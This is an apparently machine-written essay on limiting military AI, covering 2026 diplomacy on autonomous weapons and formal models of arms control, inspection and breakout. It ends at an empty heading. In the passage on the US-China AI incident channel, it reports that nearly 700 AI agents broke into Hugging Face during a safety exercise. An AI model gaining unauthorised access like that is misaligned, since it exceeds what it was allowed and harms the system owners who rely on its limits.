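# Total Disarmament Demands and Negotiated Limits in Military AI

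## Military AI and the talks about limiting it

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as picking targets, planning campaigns and breaking into computer networks. It includes general-purpose models that companies built for civilian customers, when a military uses them for such tasks. The United States and China lead the field, and Russia, Israel and other states are also developing military AI. Governments have discussed limits on one part of it, autonomous weapons, for more than a decade, but the talks have not yet produced a treaty.

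A state that fears a rival's military AI can seek safety through two kinds of agreement. It can demand that the rival give up the capability entirely and prove it has done so, or it can negotiate limits that bind both states. Either approach depends heavily on what the parties would be giving up, and people use the term "military AI" for at least four different things.

### Four things under one name

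The most familiar is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that circles over an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank is autonomous, while one that a pilot steers onto the tank by video link is not. Diplomats still disagree about the exact definition, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe two of the disputes in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, which would exclude guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and others answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" would narrow the talks too far. China, Israel,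 Russia and the United States also insist on the word "lethal", which most states would drop because they fear it could exclude weapons that injure people or damage objects. Bruun and colleagues attribute both disputes to each state's interest in how many types of weapon a future rule would cover.

Decision-support systems sort through surveillance data, propose targets or recommend a course of action, but leave the order to people. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran during the American and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Many of the diplomats and campaigners whose views Klare reports worry about speed. When proposals arrive faster, a commander has less time to think about each one, and the software's errors are more likely to kill someone.

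Nuclear command and control is the network of sensors, communication lines and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order a launch. AI could help analysts read warning data or, in the extreme case, take part in the decision to fire. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans will make any decision on using nuclear weapons.

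Armed forces can also use frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, for cyber operations, intelligence work or planning. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that American forces in Iran relied on Claude, a commercial language model from Anthropic, to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles. Claude did this work as a component of Maven, a decision-support system. In a dispute over contract terms, Anthropic had refused to license its models for domestic mass surveillance. It had also refused to license them for fully autonomous weapons until it could be sure that they would not misfire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of business with military contractors, and struck a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day.

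### Chips, training runs, weights and dual use

Developers train and run frontier models on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H200, which they install by the thousand in data centres. These chips perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. "Compute" usually means the computing power used to train or run a model, and analysts measure it in operations or numbers of chips.

A training run is the computation that produces the model. Over weeks or months, the developer feeds a program large amounts of text or other data and slightly adjusts its internal numbers after each batch until its answers improve. Training the largest models uses a great many chips at once.

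A model's weights are the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. They fit in a file that anyone with access can copy. Running one copy of a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A state that closed its training centres but kept the weights would therefore keep the capability it had already built, though it would struggle to build the next model.

AI is dual-use at nearly every level, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. The chips that train a translation model can also train a targeting model. A model that finds flaws in software for the owner to repair will find the same flaws for an intruder. A country can scrap its tanks without giving up its tractors, but it could hardly keep a modern AI industry if it had to scrap every model of military value.

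### The terms of arms control

In arms control, rivals agree to restrict the number, type, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Disarmament means removing a weapon or capability rather than limiting it. Verification means gathering and assessing evidence of whether a party is keeping an agreement. Breakout is a party's rapid return to a forbidden capability, either in secret or after leaving the agreement.

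A total demand is one party's demand that another give up a whole capability and accept verification that it has done so. A ceiling is an agreed upper limit above zero, which may be the same for each party or different.

New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Beyond that, they agreed only to keep discussing nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Talks on AI are thus starting while the two largest nuclear powers have no treaty limit on their warheads.

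Some restraints limit how a system is used without capping numbers or requiring disarmament. A rule that a human must approve every strike, for example, leaves each side free to build as many systems as it likes. Most of what governments discussed in 2026 was of this kind.

### The weapons convention

The main forum for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the treaty since 2017. Its task for 2024 to 2026 was to draft elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what legal form it would take, and support grew in the group for banning some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest. Bruun and colleagues report that 42 member states declared in September 2025 that they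 were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. Others replied that existing law was sufficient and that the experts should only clarify how it applies.

The members held their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that they agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons but did not commit to binding rules. The expert group will develop the text and recommend what legal force it should have, according to the Turkish broadcaster Anews. A binding protocol to the convention remains possible.

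Many states had wanted more from the meeting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed beforehand to start negotiating a set of rules, and campaigners noted that most countries supported work towards a treaty. Guterres had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the law of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the others. The United States and Russia took the opposite side, and both want more freedom to develop such weapons. Advocacy groups put most of the blame for years of delay on Russia.

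Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. On paper the mandate has advanced, since the experts previously had to produce elements of an instrument and must now produce the instrument itself. But the convention's 128 members still decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a binding text in 2028, as it could in 2026.

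### Votes at the United Nations and a summit in Spain

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show states' positions, but its resolutions do not bind anyone to disarm. In December 2025, 164 states voted for a resolution urging the convention's members to complete their work on autonomous weapons with a view to negotiations. Six voted against: Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. China was among the seven that abstained. The United States had voted for the previous year's text, and Bruun and colleagues attribute the change partly to the new administration and to rising tension between states. A second resolution, on military AI more broadly, passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States and Russia again voted against it.

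In October 2026 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a further resolution on autonomous weapons with the support of 163 states. The Red Cross describes it as a call to negotiate an instrument. This impressive majority is weak evidence that rivals will restrain themselves. In December 2025 the United States, Russia and Israel had voted no and China had abstained, and a rule without those four would leave out several of the states with the most to limit.

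The first UN meeting dedicated to military AI other than autonomous weapons took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Klare reports that participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia's representative rejected any binding measure. Participants broadly agreed that they should keep talking but reached no other consensus. South Korea's ambassador suggested using the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly. States also have less experience discussing this subject than autonomous weapons. In 2025, 31 governments replied when Guterres asked for views on military AI more broadly, compared with 73 that answered his earlier request about autonomous weapons.

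Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in 2023. Hiebert writes that only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, held in Spain in February 2026, signed its closing declaration, and that the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. The declaration was meant to put ideas from the earlier summits into practice. China had endorsed the first summit's text but declined to endorse the second's, which the United States had signed along with about 60 other countries.

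### Washington and Beijing

The two leading powers, the United States and China, meanwhile held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold the dialogue regularly, with the next meeting due by November, and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, for both. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

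Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger for using a hotline would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computer systems in either country. In an earlier incident, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Before a hotline could carry news of such an incident, Triolo said, each government would have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for passing those reports on. The hotline could help one side persuade the other that an accident was not an attack, but it would not limit either side's capabilities.

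The two leaders discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held the promised session of the dialogue, since press reports of the summit mention none. The main source for what the leaders agreed is Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who gave two versions in a television interview the next day. In one, "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the other, which appears in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The difference is large, since an autonomous drone that picks its own target in a border skirmish would break the first rule but might well comply with the second.

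China's account is even vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", without mentioning weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details or date. On this evidence, the November exchange produced a spoken principle about how AI is used, and neither government can yet check whether the other follows it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

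### No total demand so far

No government appears to have publicly demanded that a rival give up military AI altogether. The accounts of the Geneva conference, the June exchange and the American-Chinese summits contain no such demand, though a government could have made one privately or in a speech outside those talks. In June, participants discussed a ban on AI in targeting that would have applied to everyone.

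American export controls come closest in purpose. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese users can rent computing power. Bessent said that keeping American laboratories in the lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But Washington imposes these controls by itself, without requiring promises from Beijing or inspectors in China. China also remains free to build what it can with its own chips, and Trump himself pointed out that it makes them.

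The United States and China have not agreed on a limit for military AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as reported in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel covered by VOA that even modest cooperation is hard, partly because the United States is ahead and China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

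## Why rivals arm when both would gain from a limit

States have armed without any agreed limit for most of history, so the lack of a deal on military AI is not unusual. It is still puzzling, because arming is expensive and much of it cancels out. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) puts global military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion, or about 2.2% of world output. If two rivals each double their forces, the balance between them hardly changes and both are poorer. Had they agreed to stay where they were, they would have been about as safe and saved the money.

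### The bargaining account of war

Political scientists first studied this puzzle in the case of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when they could agree beforehand on roughly the terms the war will produce and avoid the losses. He imagines two players dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each player $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30, from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. The range exists because both sides lose something by fighting, and it holds for any leaders who do not enjoy gambling, provided they can divide whatever is in dispute.

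Private information is one of two things that can keep rational governments out of that range. Each government knows things about its own forces that the other does not, and each has reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms. If both players in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Talking may not solve this, because even a weak government can boast, and a government that proves its strength by revealing how it plans to win may ruin the plan.

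The other obstacle is a commitment problem: one side will later have reason to break a deal and cannot credibly promise not to. To extend Fearon's example, suppose that the players will divide the money next year, when one player's odds of winning a fight will have risen from 50% to 80%. A fight will then be worth nothing to the weaker player, who has a 20% chance of $100 and still pays the $20, so the stronger player could keep nearly everything. Both would gain if the stronger player promised today to hand over $40 next year, but nothing would enforce that promise once the odds had changed. The weaker player therefore does better to fight now, when a fight is worth $30, even though neither player is mistaken about the other's strength or motives. Fearon's general point is that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later.

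Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, puts more weight on commitment problems than on lack of information as a cause of war. Learning more about Hitler's aims in the late 1930s made Britain more willing to fight, whereas in the standard information models a government that knows its opponent's terms always prefers to meet them. Powell also attributes preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over assets that bring future strength, such as the Golan Heights, to commitment problems. In each case, power can shift so far and so fast that promises made now can't be relied on later. A separate mechanism in his account directly concerns arming. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may prefer one war that could remove the threat to paying for deterrence forever.

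Both obstacles plausibly apply to military AI. Companies and armed forces keep secret much of what their systems can do, and a state that expects a rival's next models to change the balance of power has little reason to rely on terms that reflect the current one.

### A model of arming and inspection

Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation for the lack of arms control, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete. A state that means to keep its word could allow enough inspection for the other side to notice cheating at once, and then neither would need to trust the other. They built a model to find out why states so often do without such inspection.

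The model has two states with a dispute between them. One of them, the arming side, could build a new weapon. The other, the monitor, wants to prevent that. (Coe and Vaynman also work out a version in which both states can arm, with similar results.) Each period of the game runs as follows:

1. The monitor either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers a division of the disputed benefits for that period. "Conflict" covers any costly response, including invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and a build-up of the monitor's own forces.
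2. The arming side chooses whether to open itself to inspection. It then accepts the offer, or rejects it and brings on the conflict.
3. After accepting, the arming side decides whether to invest in the weapon. An attempt costs something and may fail. If it succeeds, everyone knows at once.
4. If the attempt fails, the monitor may detect it before the next period begins. Detection is more likely when the arming side is open to inspection. The model has no false alarms, which would make agreement harder because they would punish a state that had complied.

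Coe and Vaynman assume that the weapon is worth pursuing if there is no agreement. The arming side then invests in every period, and the monitor either tolerates it or starts a conflict. The arming side also stays closed to inspection, because inspectors would learn things that could help the monitor in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in their article's online appendix that staying closed doesn't hide the arming itself, since both sides know about it.

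Under an agreement, the monitor offers the arming side a larger share of the benefits, and the arming side leaves the weapon alone. If the monitor catches an attempt, the agreement ends. Coe and Vaynman first consider an agreement without inspections, for which the monitor relies on its own satellites, spies and intercepted messages. It can work if, and only if,

**δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)**

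where

- δ (delta) is how much a benefit in the next period is worth today, as a fraction of the same benefit now;
- λ (lambda) is the chance that one period's attempt produces the weapon;
- τ (tau) is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- k is the cost of one attempt;
- W is the value to the arming side of its position once it has the weapon;
- V is the value to the arming side of its position if the monitor punishes it;
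- S is the surplus, meaning the total value available to both sides minus what they would have between them after the agreement collapsed.

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. One secret attempt costs k and, with probability λ, brings the improvement from V to W one period later. The left-hand side is the expected loss from cheating. The monitor can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, since it would rather end the agreement than give more. The arming side forfeits that reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes public, or if it fails and the monitor detects it. The bracket is the sum of those two probabilities.

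An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the disputed benefits are worth 1 per period, so their discounted total is 10. An immediate conflict would be worth 6.3 to the monitor and 2 to the arming side. It would destroy the remaining 1.7, which is the surplus S that an agreement would save. V is 2 because, with these numbers, the monitor would rather start a conflict than tolerate further arming. An attempt costs 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, and the weapon would raise the arming side's position to 6.

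The temptation is then −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × (6 − 2) = 0.62. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1.7 = 0.306 + 1.224τ. The two are equal when τ is about 0.26, so the monitor needs only about a 26% chance per period of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. This is enough because each attempt will probably fail, and a side caught arming loses its reward permanently.

The detection rate the monitor needs is sensitive to how fast the arming side can succeed. If one attempt had a 30% chance of producing the weapon instead of 20%, the monitor would need to detect about 49% of unfinished attempts. A larger W also raises the required rate, which matters when the agreed limit is zero and even a few forbidden weapons would change the balance. Coe and Vaynman also expect dual-use technology to be harder to limit because it is harder to monitor. Warships are large and distinctive, so a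 monitor can spot them from a distance, but cyber weapons resemble ordinary software, so τ is low.

### When inspection exposes too much

If the monitor's own intelligence falls short, the arming side can raise τ by admitting inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors could learn only whether anyone was building the forbidden weapon, some level of inspection would always make an agreement possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect detection, a state that started to arm would face the same response as it would with no agreement. The monitor would lose nothing by entering an agreement, and both sides would save money for as long as it lasted.

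Real inspectors see more than that. Someone who visits a base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns where the guards stand and what else is in the sheds. Inspection that proves compliance can thus reveal secrets that would help the monitor in a conflict, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency-security trade-off. It brings in a second condition. If M is the value of a conflict to the monitor while its rival is open to inspection, an agreement with inspections also requires that

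**1 + δM − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)**

The right-hand side is the total value available, which is 10 in the example. The left-hand side is the sum of what each state could get by leaving the agreement. The monitor could attack while it still had the inspectors' information, and the arming side could expel the inspectors and begin to arm openly. (The 1 is the current period's benefits, which the two states have already divided.) If these alternatives are together worth more than the total, no division will keep both states in the agreement.

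With the numbers above, the condition becomes 3.42 + 0.9M ≤ 10, so inspection must not raise M, the monitor's conflict value, from 6.3 to more than about 7.3. Even a smaller increase makes the first condition harder to meet. Suppose that inspectors' knowledge raised the monitor's conflict value to 7 and lowered the arming side's to 1.3. The monitor would then refuse any agreement worth less than 7 to it, leaving at most 3 for the arming side, compared with 3.7 before. This makes the weapon more attractive by comparison and raises the detection rate the agreement needs from 26% to about 36%.

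Two states can fail to agree on a limit even when both would gain from one. Suppose agreeing would save them 1.7 between them, but they have only two inspection schemes to choose from. Wide access would catch 60% of attempts but raise M to 8, so the monitor would be better off attacking. Narrow access would reveal very little but catch only 20% of attempts, so the arming side would cheat. The cause is again a commitment problem, this time on the monitor's side, because it cannot credibly promise to ignore what its inspectors learn.

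The severity of the trade-off depends on how closely inspectors have to look and what else they would find at the same sites. A ban on producing nuclear explosive material is fairly easy to check because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning the material into bombs would require visits to many military bases, where a small team could do the work quickly and pass it off as tests of ordinary explosives. Inspectors would also learn fewer secrets at a civilian factory in a country with a free press than at a weapons laboratory in a closed country.

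The attempts to limit air and land forces between the world wars fit this account well. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to bombers, and conscription let a country expand its army at short notice, so intelligence from a distance was not enough. Inspection could be more effective. The Allies had inspected Germany closely after the First World War, and even the French, who were the most suspicious of Germany, accepted that the system had worked. But Britain refused similar inspections. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and ministers feared that inspectors would expose what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", giving France reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States worried about what the Japanese would learn of its defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed on limits for air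 or land forces, although they did limit large warships, which each could count without inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in Iraq's resistance to weapons inspectors after 1991 and in the superpowers' negotiations over missiles. They note that the arms races in their three settings account for nearly 40% of all military spending over the past two centuries. This figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused, since governments in each setting also had other reasons to keep arming. Better evidence comes from the cabinet papers and memoirs, in which officials said they refused inspection because it would expose secrets.

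### Where AI falls

Nearly every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have limited many weapons. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain which ones. They rate technologies on two scales. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, which determines how closely a monitor has to look. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might pick up. They rate 24 weapons technologies this way, some of which changed position on the scales over time, and compare the results with the record of negotiations.

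| Military use easy to tell from civilian use? | Use of the technology | Effect on agreements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrow | Few obstacles | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
| No | Narrow | Close inspection needed, but states can tolerate it | Nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| Yes | Wide | States use their own intelligence or restrict inspectors' access | Warships, combat aircraft, tanks |
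| No | Wide | Almost no agreements | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone". They place five technologies in it and find only one agreement among them, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious problems with verification. Their ratings involve a good deal of judgement, and they knew how the negotiations had turned out when they made them. The history of satellites is more persuasive, because a single technology moved from one category to another. In the 1960s military and civilian satellites looked different and did only a few jobs. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit without inspections, since American officials were confident that they could spot a violation. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and satellites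 served armies, shipping companies and surveyors. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal too much.

Relations between the superpowers also worsened in those years, which might explain the failure just as well. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and that the two governments had signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June of that year. This answers the objection for the first round of talks but is less convincing for the second, which took place when relations were much worse.

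Vaynman and Volpe rate AI poorly on both scales. The signs that a system has a military purpose would be hidden in its code, so a monitor would need access to its inner workings to find them. AI is also spreading through armed forces and the economy, so a state that opened one system to inspection might expose many others. They conclude that efforts to control AI face "insurmountable challenges". The American use of Claude, a commercial model, in the Iran strikes supports both ratings for frontier models.

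Vaynman and Volpe's verdict on AI is less secure than it sounds, because AI was not one of the 24 technologies they rated. They left out anything that only improves other weapons or forms a part of them, such as microprocessors, and much of military AI belongs in that group. They are therefore extending a pattern from one kind of technology to another. They also rate AI as a single technology, although its uses differ. Software that helps decide on a nuclear launch has no close civilian equivalent and does one narrow job, but the secrets around it are among the most sensitive that any state has. Autonomous drones belong to a category they did rate, drones, which falls in the dead zone. The data centres that train large models are physical sites, which a monitor may be able to find and count even if it cannot read the code that runs inside them.

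States could escape the dead zone by giving up the civilian use too. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s might have banned motor vehicles altogether. No one would then have had to distinguish military lorries from civilian ones, and spies could probably have checked compliance without inspectors. But the powers would have given up the entire civilian benefit of motor transport. A ban on all advanced AI would have the same advantage and drawback, and the loss would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI.

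Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of their capabilities. Rivals can then check compliance by watching for visible effects, without inspecting laboratories. The disadvantage is that they can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. The understanding between Trump and Xi limits behaviour, but a rival usually cannot see from outside whether a human took part in a decision.

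### Political change and the wish for superiority

Technology changes more slowly than the mood of negotiations, so it cannot by itself explain why an agreement becomes possible in one year and not the year before. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Jane Vaynman, who co-wrote both studies above, explains the rest through domestic politics. She argues that arms control agreements become more likely when a new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest makes a state harder to predict. She counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only a little more common than wars between states.

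Vaynman describes two ways in which uncertainty can help produce arms agreements, though political scientists usually treat it as a cause of conflict. States that trusted each other and had only informal understandings may begin to doubt each other, and they hedge by writing the understandings down and adding some light reporting. Rivals that had signed nothing because they expected each other to cheat may begin to think cooperation is worth trying. A government that was 90% sure its rival would cheat might now put the chance at 60%. It still expects cheating, but an agreement has become a reasonable gamble, provided that close monitoring limits the loss if the rival does cheat. Neither side has to believe that the other's new leaders are reformers. In September 1987, three months before the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range missiles, Reagan's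 advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate.

Political upheaval can only be part of the explanation, because governments change often and agreements remain rare. Military AI poses a further difficulty because suspicious rivals will risk an agreement only with close monitoring. If inspecting AI exposes as much as Vaynman and Volpe fear, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing could make both governments more willing to sign but still leave them without terms that either could accept.

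Some scholars and officials see no puzzle in why rivals arm. They think states care first about security and trust only superior forces or very strong defences to provide it, so a state arms because it wants to be ahead. Vaynman describes this view without entering the debate, but Coe and Vaynman answer that a government that wants superiority should still want to get it as cheaply as possible. If an arms race would leave one side with twice the other's forces, an agreement fixing the same ratio at a lower level would preserve that lead and save both sides money. Wanting superiority therefore rules out equal limits but not every agreement.

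This answer works only if both sides expect the race to end in roughly the same way. If each thinks it will win, they are like Fearon's players who both value a fight at $80, and no ratio will satisfy them. The United States and China may well be in that position over AI, since Bessent wants to keep the American lead and McGuire thinks China believes it can catch up. Beijing would consider an agreement unfair if it locked in the American lead, while Washington would think it was giving too much away if the terms assumed China would catch up. Inspection would not settle this, because it can show what a rival has today but not what its next generation of models will be able to do. A short agreement with a fixed date for renegotiation might help, since neither government would have to base its security on one forecast for long.

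## Total disarmament compared with a ceiling

Rivals negotiating a ceiling can argue for years over the number. A demand for total disarmament sets the number at zero, but the parties still have to agree on what must be eliminated. The word "disarmament" doesn't settle this. Seymour Melman, who edited the 1958 study *Inspection for Disarmament*, used it for both the partial and the total elimination of a weapon.

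### Five features of a demand

Two governments can both demand "total" disarmament and want almost entirely different things. A demand's meaning depends on how much it covers, whom it binds, how long it lasts, what proof it requires and who has to act first.

The narrowest demands prohibit a particular use of AI. For example, a state may keep an AI system but may not let it decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Wider demands prohibit a category of weapon, such as autonomous weapons that target people, but allow other military AI. The widest prohibit a whole capability. A state that gave up military AI entirely would lose its target-finding software, cyber tools and planning aids, and would also promise not to build systems that nobody has yet thought of.

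A demand may bind both sides or only one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* identifies disarmament, stability and advantage as distinct reasons states negotiate limits. People who seek disarmament think that armed forces and arms makers push states into war, and they want to shrink both. Those who seek stability want to limit the weapons that most reward striking first. Those who seek advantage think that some states are much more likely than others to start wars, so peace depends on keeping the dangerous ones weak. Rome sought advantage when it disarmed Carthage, as did the victors who limited German forces at Versailles. A government that keeps its own military AI but tells a rival to scrap theirs is also seeking advantage, even if it speaks of disarmament.

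A ban on training military models can last for a fixed term or be permanent. A state that stopped for two years would fall behind, but it would keep most of its engineers and could resume on a known date. Under a permanent ban, it would gradually lose its engineering teams too.

Proof of disarmament can mean a signed declaration, the witnessed destruction of declared weapons or a continuing search for hidden ones. SIPRI's *The politics of verification* recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1961 on principles for general and complete disarmament but immediately disagreed about what proof to require. The American negotiator, John McCloy, insisted that inspectors also check that the forces each side kept did not exceed the agreed levels. The Soviet negotiator, Valerian Zorin, replied that Moscow would accept strict control over disarmament but not over armaments. Under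 Zorin's rule, inspectors could confirm the destruction of a hundred missiles but not whether another hundred remained elsewhere.

A government can also ask for proof because it expects a refusal. According to the chief American negotiator in the first strategic arms talks, President Nixon told his delegation to raise on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known that Moscow would almost certainly refuse inspection.

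The United States and the Soviet Union had already disagreed in 1946 about whether control or disarmament should come first. On 14 June the American representative, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority to take charge of atomic energy. The United States would hand over control in stages, once the authority was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko proposed for the Soviet Union that states should first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and then work out how to check compliance. According to SIPRI, Washington thought promises without control were empty, while Moscow thought inspection without disarmament was espionage. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin later compared the American approach to arguing about how to store a bearskin while the bear was still in the woods. An American could answer that there is little point in agreeing to disarm before finding out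 whether compliance can be checked.

The table compares two invented demands on military AI, either of which a government could describe as total.

| Feature | Mutual ban on one category | One side's surrender of a whole technology |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Autonomous weapons that target people | All military AI, and the civilian models and chips that could replace it |
| Parties bound | Both | Only the rival |
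| Duration | Ten years, renewable | Permanent |
| Proof | Inspection of the weapons and the factories that make them | Inspection of data centres, code and staff records |
| First move | Both destroy their stocks in matching stages | The rival disarms before it receives anything |

A state could accept a mutual ban on one category of weapon and remain a leading military power, but giving up military AI altogether would leave it dependent on its rival's goodwill and without much of a modern AI industry. Success with bans on single categories is therefore poor evidence that a state will give up a whole technology. Supporters of disarmament praise the 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union for eliminating an entire category of weapons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that the category was limited to land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres,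 and that the treaty bound only two countries.

### What zero could mean for AI

Suppose a state agrees to give up military AI and starts by deleting the weights of its military models. It keeps its chips, data, engineers and civilian models. If the demand covered only its armed forces' use of AI, the state has complied. But this would not satisfy a rival worried about next year, because the engineers could use the old military data to adapt a civilian model, perhaps within weeks. The rival also can't be sure the weights are gone, because watching an official erase one copy doesn't show whether others exist.

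The state then deletes its data, such as labelled pictures of tanks, recordings of radar signals and logs of exercises. New military models would take longer to build and would probably be worse at first. But the state's drones and satellites would record new data every day unless it gave them up too.

Next it disbands its military AI units, and the engineers take jobs in companies that make delivery drones or security software. This is a real loss, because people who have built a weapon together know things they never wrote down. But they can come back, and their civilian work may keep many of their skills in practice.

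If the state also gives up its advanced civilian models and the chips that train them, rebuilding military AI would be slow, because it would have to obtain new chips and train a model from scratch. But its universities would still teach the published research, so a strict inspector could object that the state is still able to rebuild military AI eventually.

Each of these steps slows rearmament, but none turns an armed state into a disarmed one. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed the same difficulty with nuclear weapons. In 1976, two years after India tested a nuclear device that it described as peaceful, he asked whether India had the bomb. He concluded that people who asked this hardly cared whether India had a finished weapon in storage. They wanted to know whether it had the staff, laboratories and equipment to produce one. He compared the question to asking whether Switzerland has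 an army, and answered that it didn't really, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (Schelling, 2009), he suggested answering with a schedule of how many weapons a government could produce, and how soon.

The same kind of schedule would make a demand for zero military AI much clearer. The parties would have to say whether a return to military AI should take at least a week, six months or five years, and this would determine what the state had to give up. A week's delay might require little more than deleting the military models, while a five-year delay would probably require giving up the chips and the means of making more.

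### The arithmetic of breakout

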